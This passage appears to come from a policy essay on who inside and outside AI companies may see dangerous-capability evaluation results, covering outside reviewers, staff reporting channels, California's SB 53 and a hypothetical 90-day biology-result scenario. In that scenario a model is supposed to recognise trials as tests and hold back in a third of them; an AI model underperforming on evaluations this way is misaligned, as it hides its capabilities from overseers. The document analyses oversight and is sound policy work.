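| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

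A right to veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR's arrangement is better. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

Apollo also agreed not to publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a remark, but an employee who has noticed a fault is often the best source. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it weakens Apollo's conclusions.

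### How staff can object

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can choose from recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect the person who reported from retaliation. It tells the board about all reports every quarter, and immediately about any substantiated report involving a material safety risk. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic's policy page. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

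These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy, but a restriction can do harm without breaching it. A company could give the full report to the required 200 people, as it promised, and still leave out the one engineer who would have spotted a mistake. A right of appeal would suit that engineer better, because she could argue that she needs the report without accusing anyone of misconduct.

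California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

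A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition clearly includes a biology tester, probably excludes the engineer who maintains the test software, and excludes contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a badly run evaluation may be legal.

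SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and private safety organisations. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made other OpenAI staff more careful about what they share, including with colleagues. About six weeks later, the company signed its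 agreements with outside assessors, who now have an authorised way to see some internal evidence.

Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect them for reporting security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. The bill does not appear to have passed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, includes a different kind of check, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

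All these protections depend on what a person has been able to learn. Only employees who know about a problem and are covered by the law can report it with the law's full protection. Suppose a company has 300 covered employees, and 40 of them are among the 60 people who can read a faulty biology result. Those 40 can make a fully protected report. If the company cuts access to ten testers, at most ten people can, and they would be reporting their own mistake.

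SB 53 forbids a company to stop covered employees from disclosing what they know, but a need-to-know rule limits what they learn, so the company can prevent disclosures without threatening anyone. A catalogue of results weakens this effect, because an employee who is refused access to a listed result can still report that it exists and that the company refused to show it to her.

### A biology result over 90 days

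Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. In one transcript, the model corrects a laboratory protocol at a step where specialists had expected a novice to fail. The company uses tiered reports, a catalogue with appeals, a reviewer pool and expiry dates.

| | Who learns what | Who can challenge the restriction | Under a strict need-to-know rule |
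| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | All safety teams and decision-makers learn the verdict. The safeguards team gets the threat pathway. Eight testers and six pool reviewers can open the transcripts. | Pool reviewers, and anyone who sees the catalogue entry | Testers and decision-makers know. Safeguards staff get a list of topics to block, and security staff an order to tighten protection. |
| Day 7 | All staff learn the verdict and scores. Alignment and elicitation specialists have edited transcripts. | Any employee whose request the testers refused, through the appeals panel | The same people know, plus a few whom they have told informally. |
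| Day 90 | The public has the verdict, the scores and a report with marked redactions. Outside reviewers have the full report. | Outside reviewers, in public; staff, through the appeals panel and reporting channels | The public has the verdict. Inside the company, the day 1 list still applies to everything else. |

On day 1, the company sends out the verdict and requires whoever runs each service that uses the model to confirm that its biology filter is on. Anthropic's contractor platforms show why this check matters. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters and the record of flagged conversations on platforms that about 50,000 people could use. Anthropic had announced the filters publicly, so knowing the verdict was evidently not enough to make anyone check. Under strict need-to-know, the engineer who runs such a platform would get neither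 the verdict nor the request to check.

Adding the six pool reviewers makes a leak slightly more likely. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, going from eight readers to 14 raises the chance of a leak from 0.8% to 1.4%. If the testers have missed an error and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it, the six together have a 47% chance. When there is certainly an error, adding them is worthwhile unless a leak would be more than about 80 times as harmful as the mistake. When only one evaluation in ten contains an error, that threshold falls to about eight times. A leak of a working protocol could easily be that much worse, so the company should cut the protocol's crucial steps from the version most of the six read, and one or two biologists can check the full text.

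By day 7, an alignment specialist has read the edited transcripts and suspects that the model recognised some of the trials as tests. She asks for the unedited versions, and the testers refuse, but the panel lets her read them on a screen for one day. If she finds that the model held back in a third of the trials, the verdict stands, but the model is more capable than its score indicates and may be close to the next threshold. A strict need-to-know rule would probably have stopped her at the start, because she couldn't show that she needed the transcripts without already knowing what was in them.

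On day 90, the restrictions come up for review. Public models now do as well without the testers' elicitation method, so the restriction on the method lapses. No public model can reproduce the corrected protocol, so a manager from outside the testing team renews the restriction on it for another 90 days and records why. The training team still can't read the test questions, because the company plans to use them again.

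The company chose to invite the outside reviewers. If it followed Anthropic's policy, a biology threshold wouldn't have required it to, although the Trust could have demanded a review. Under the strict rule, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the list. Two of the eight testers might have moved to other teams by then and still be able to open the protocol.
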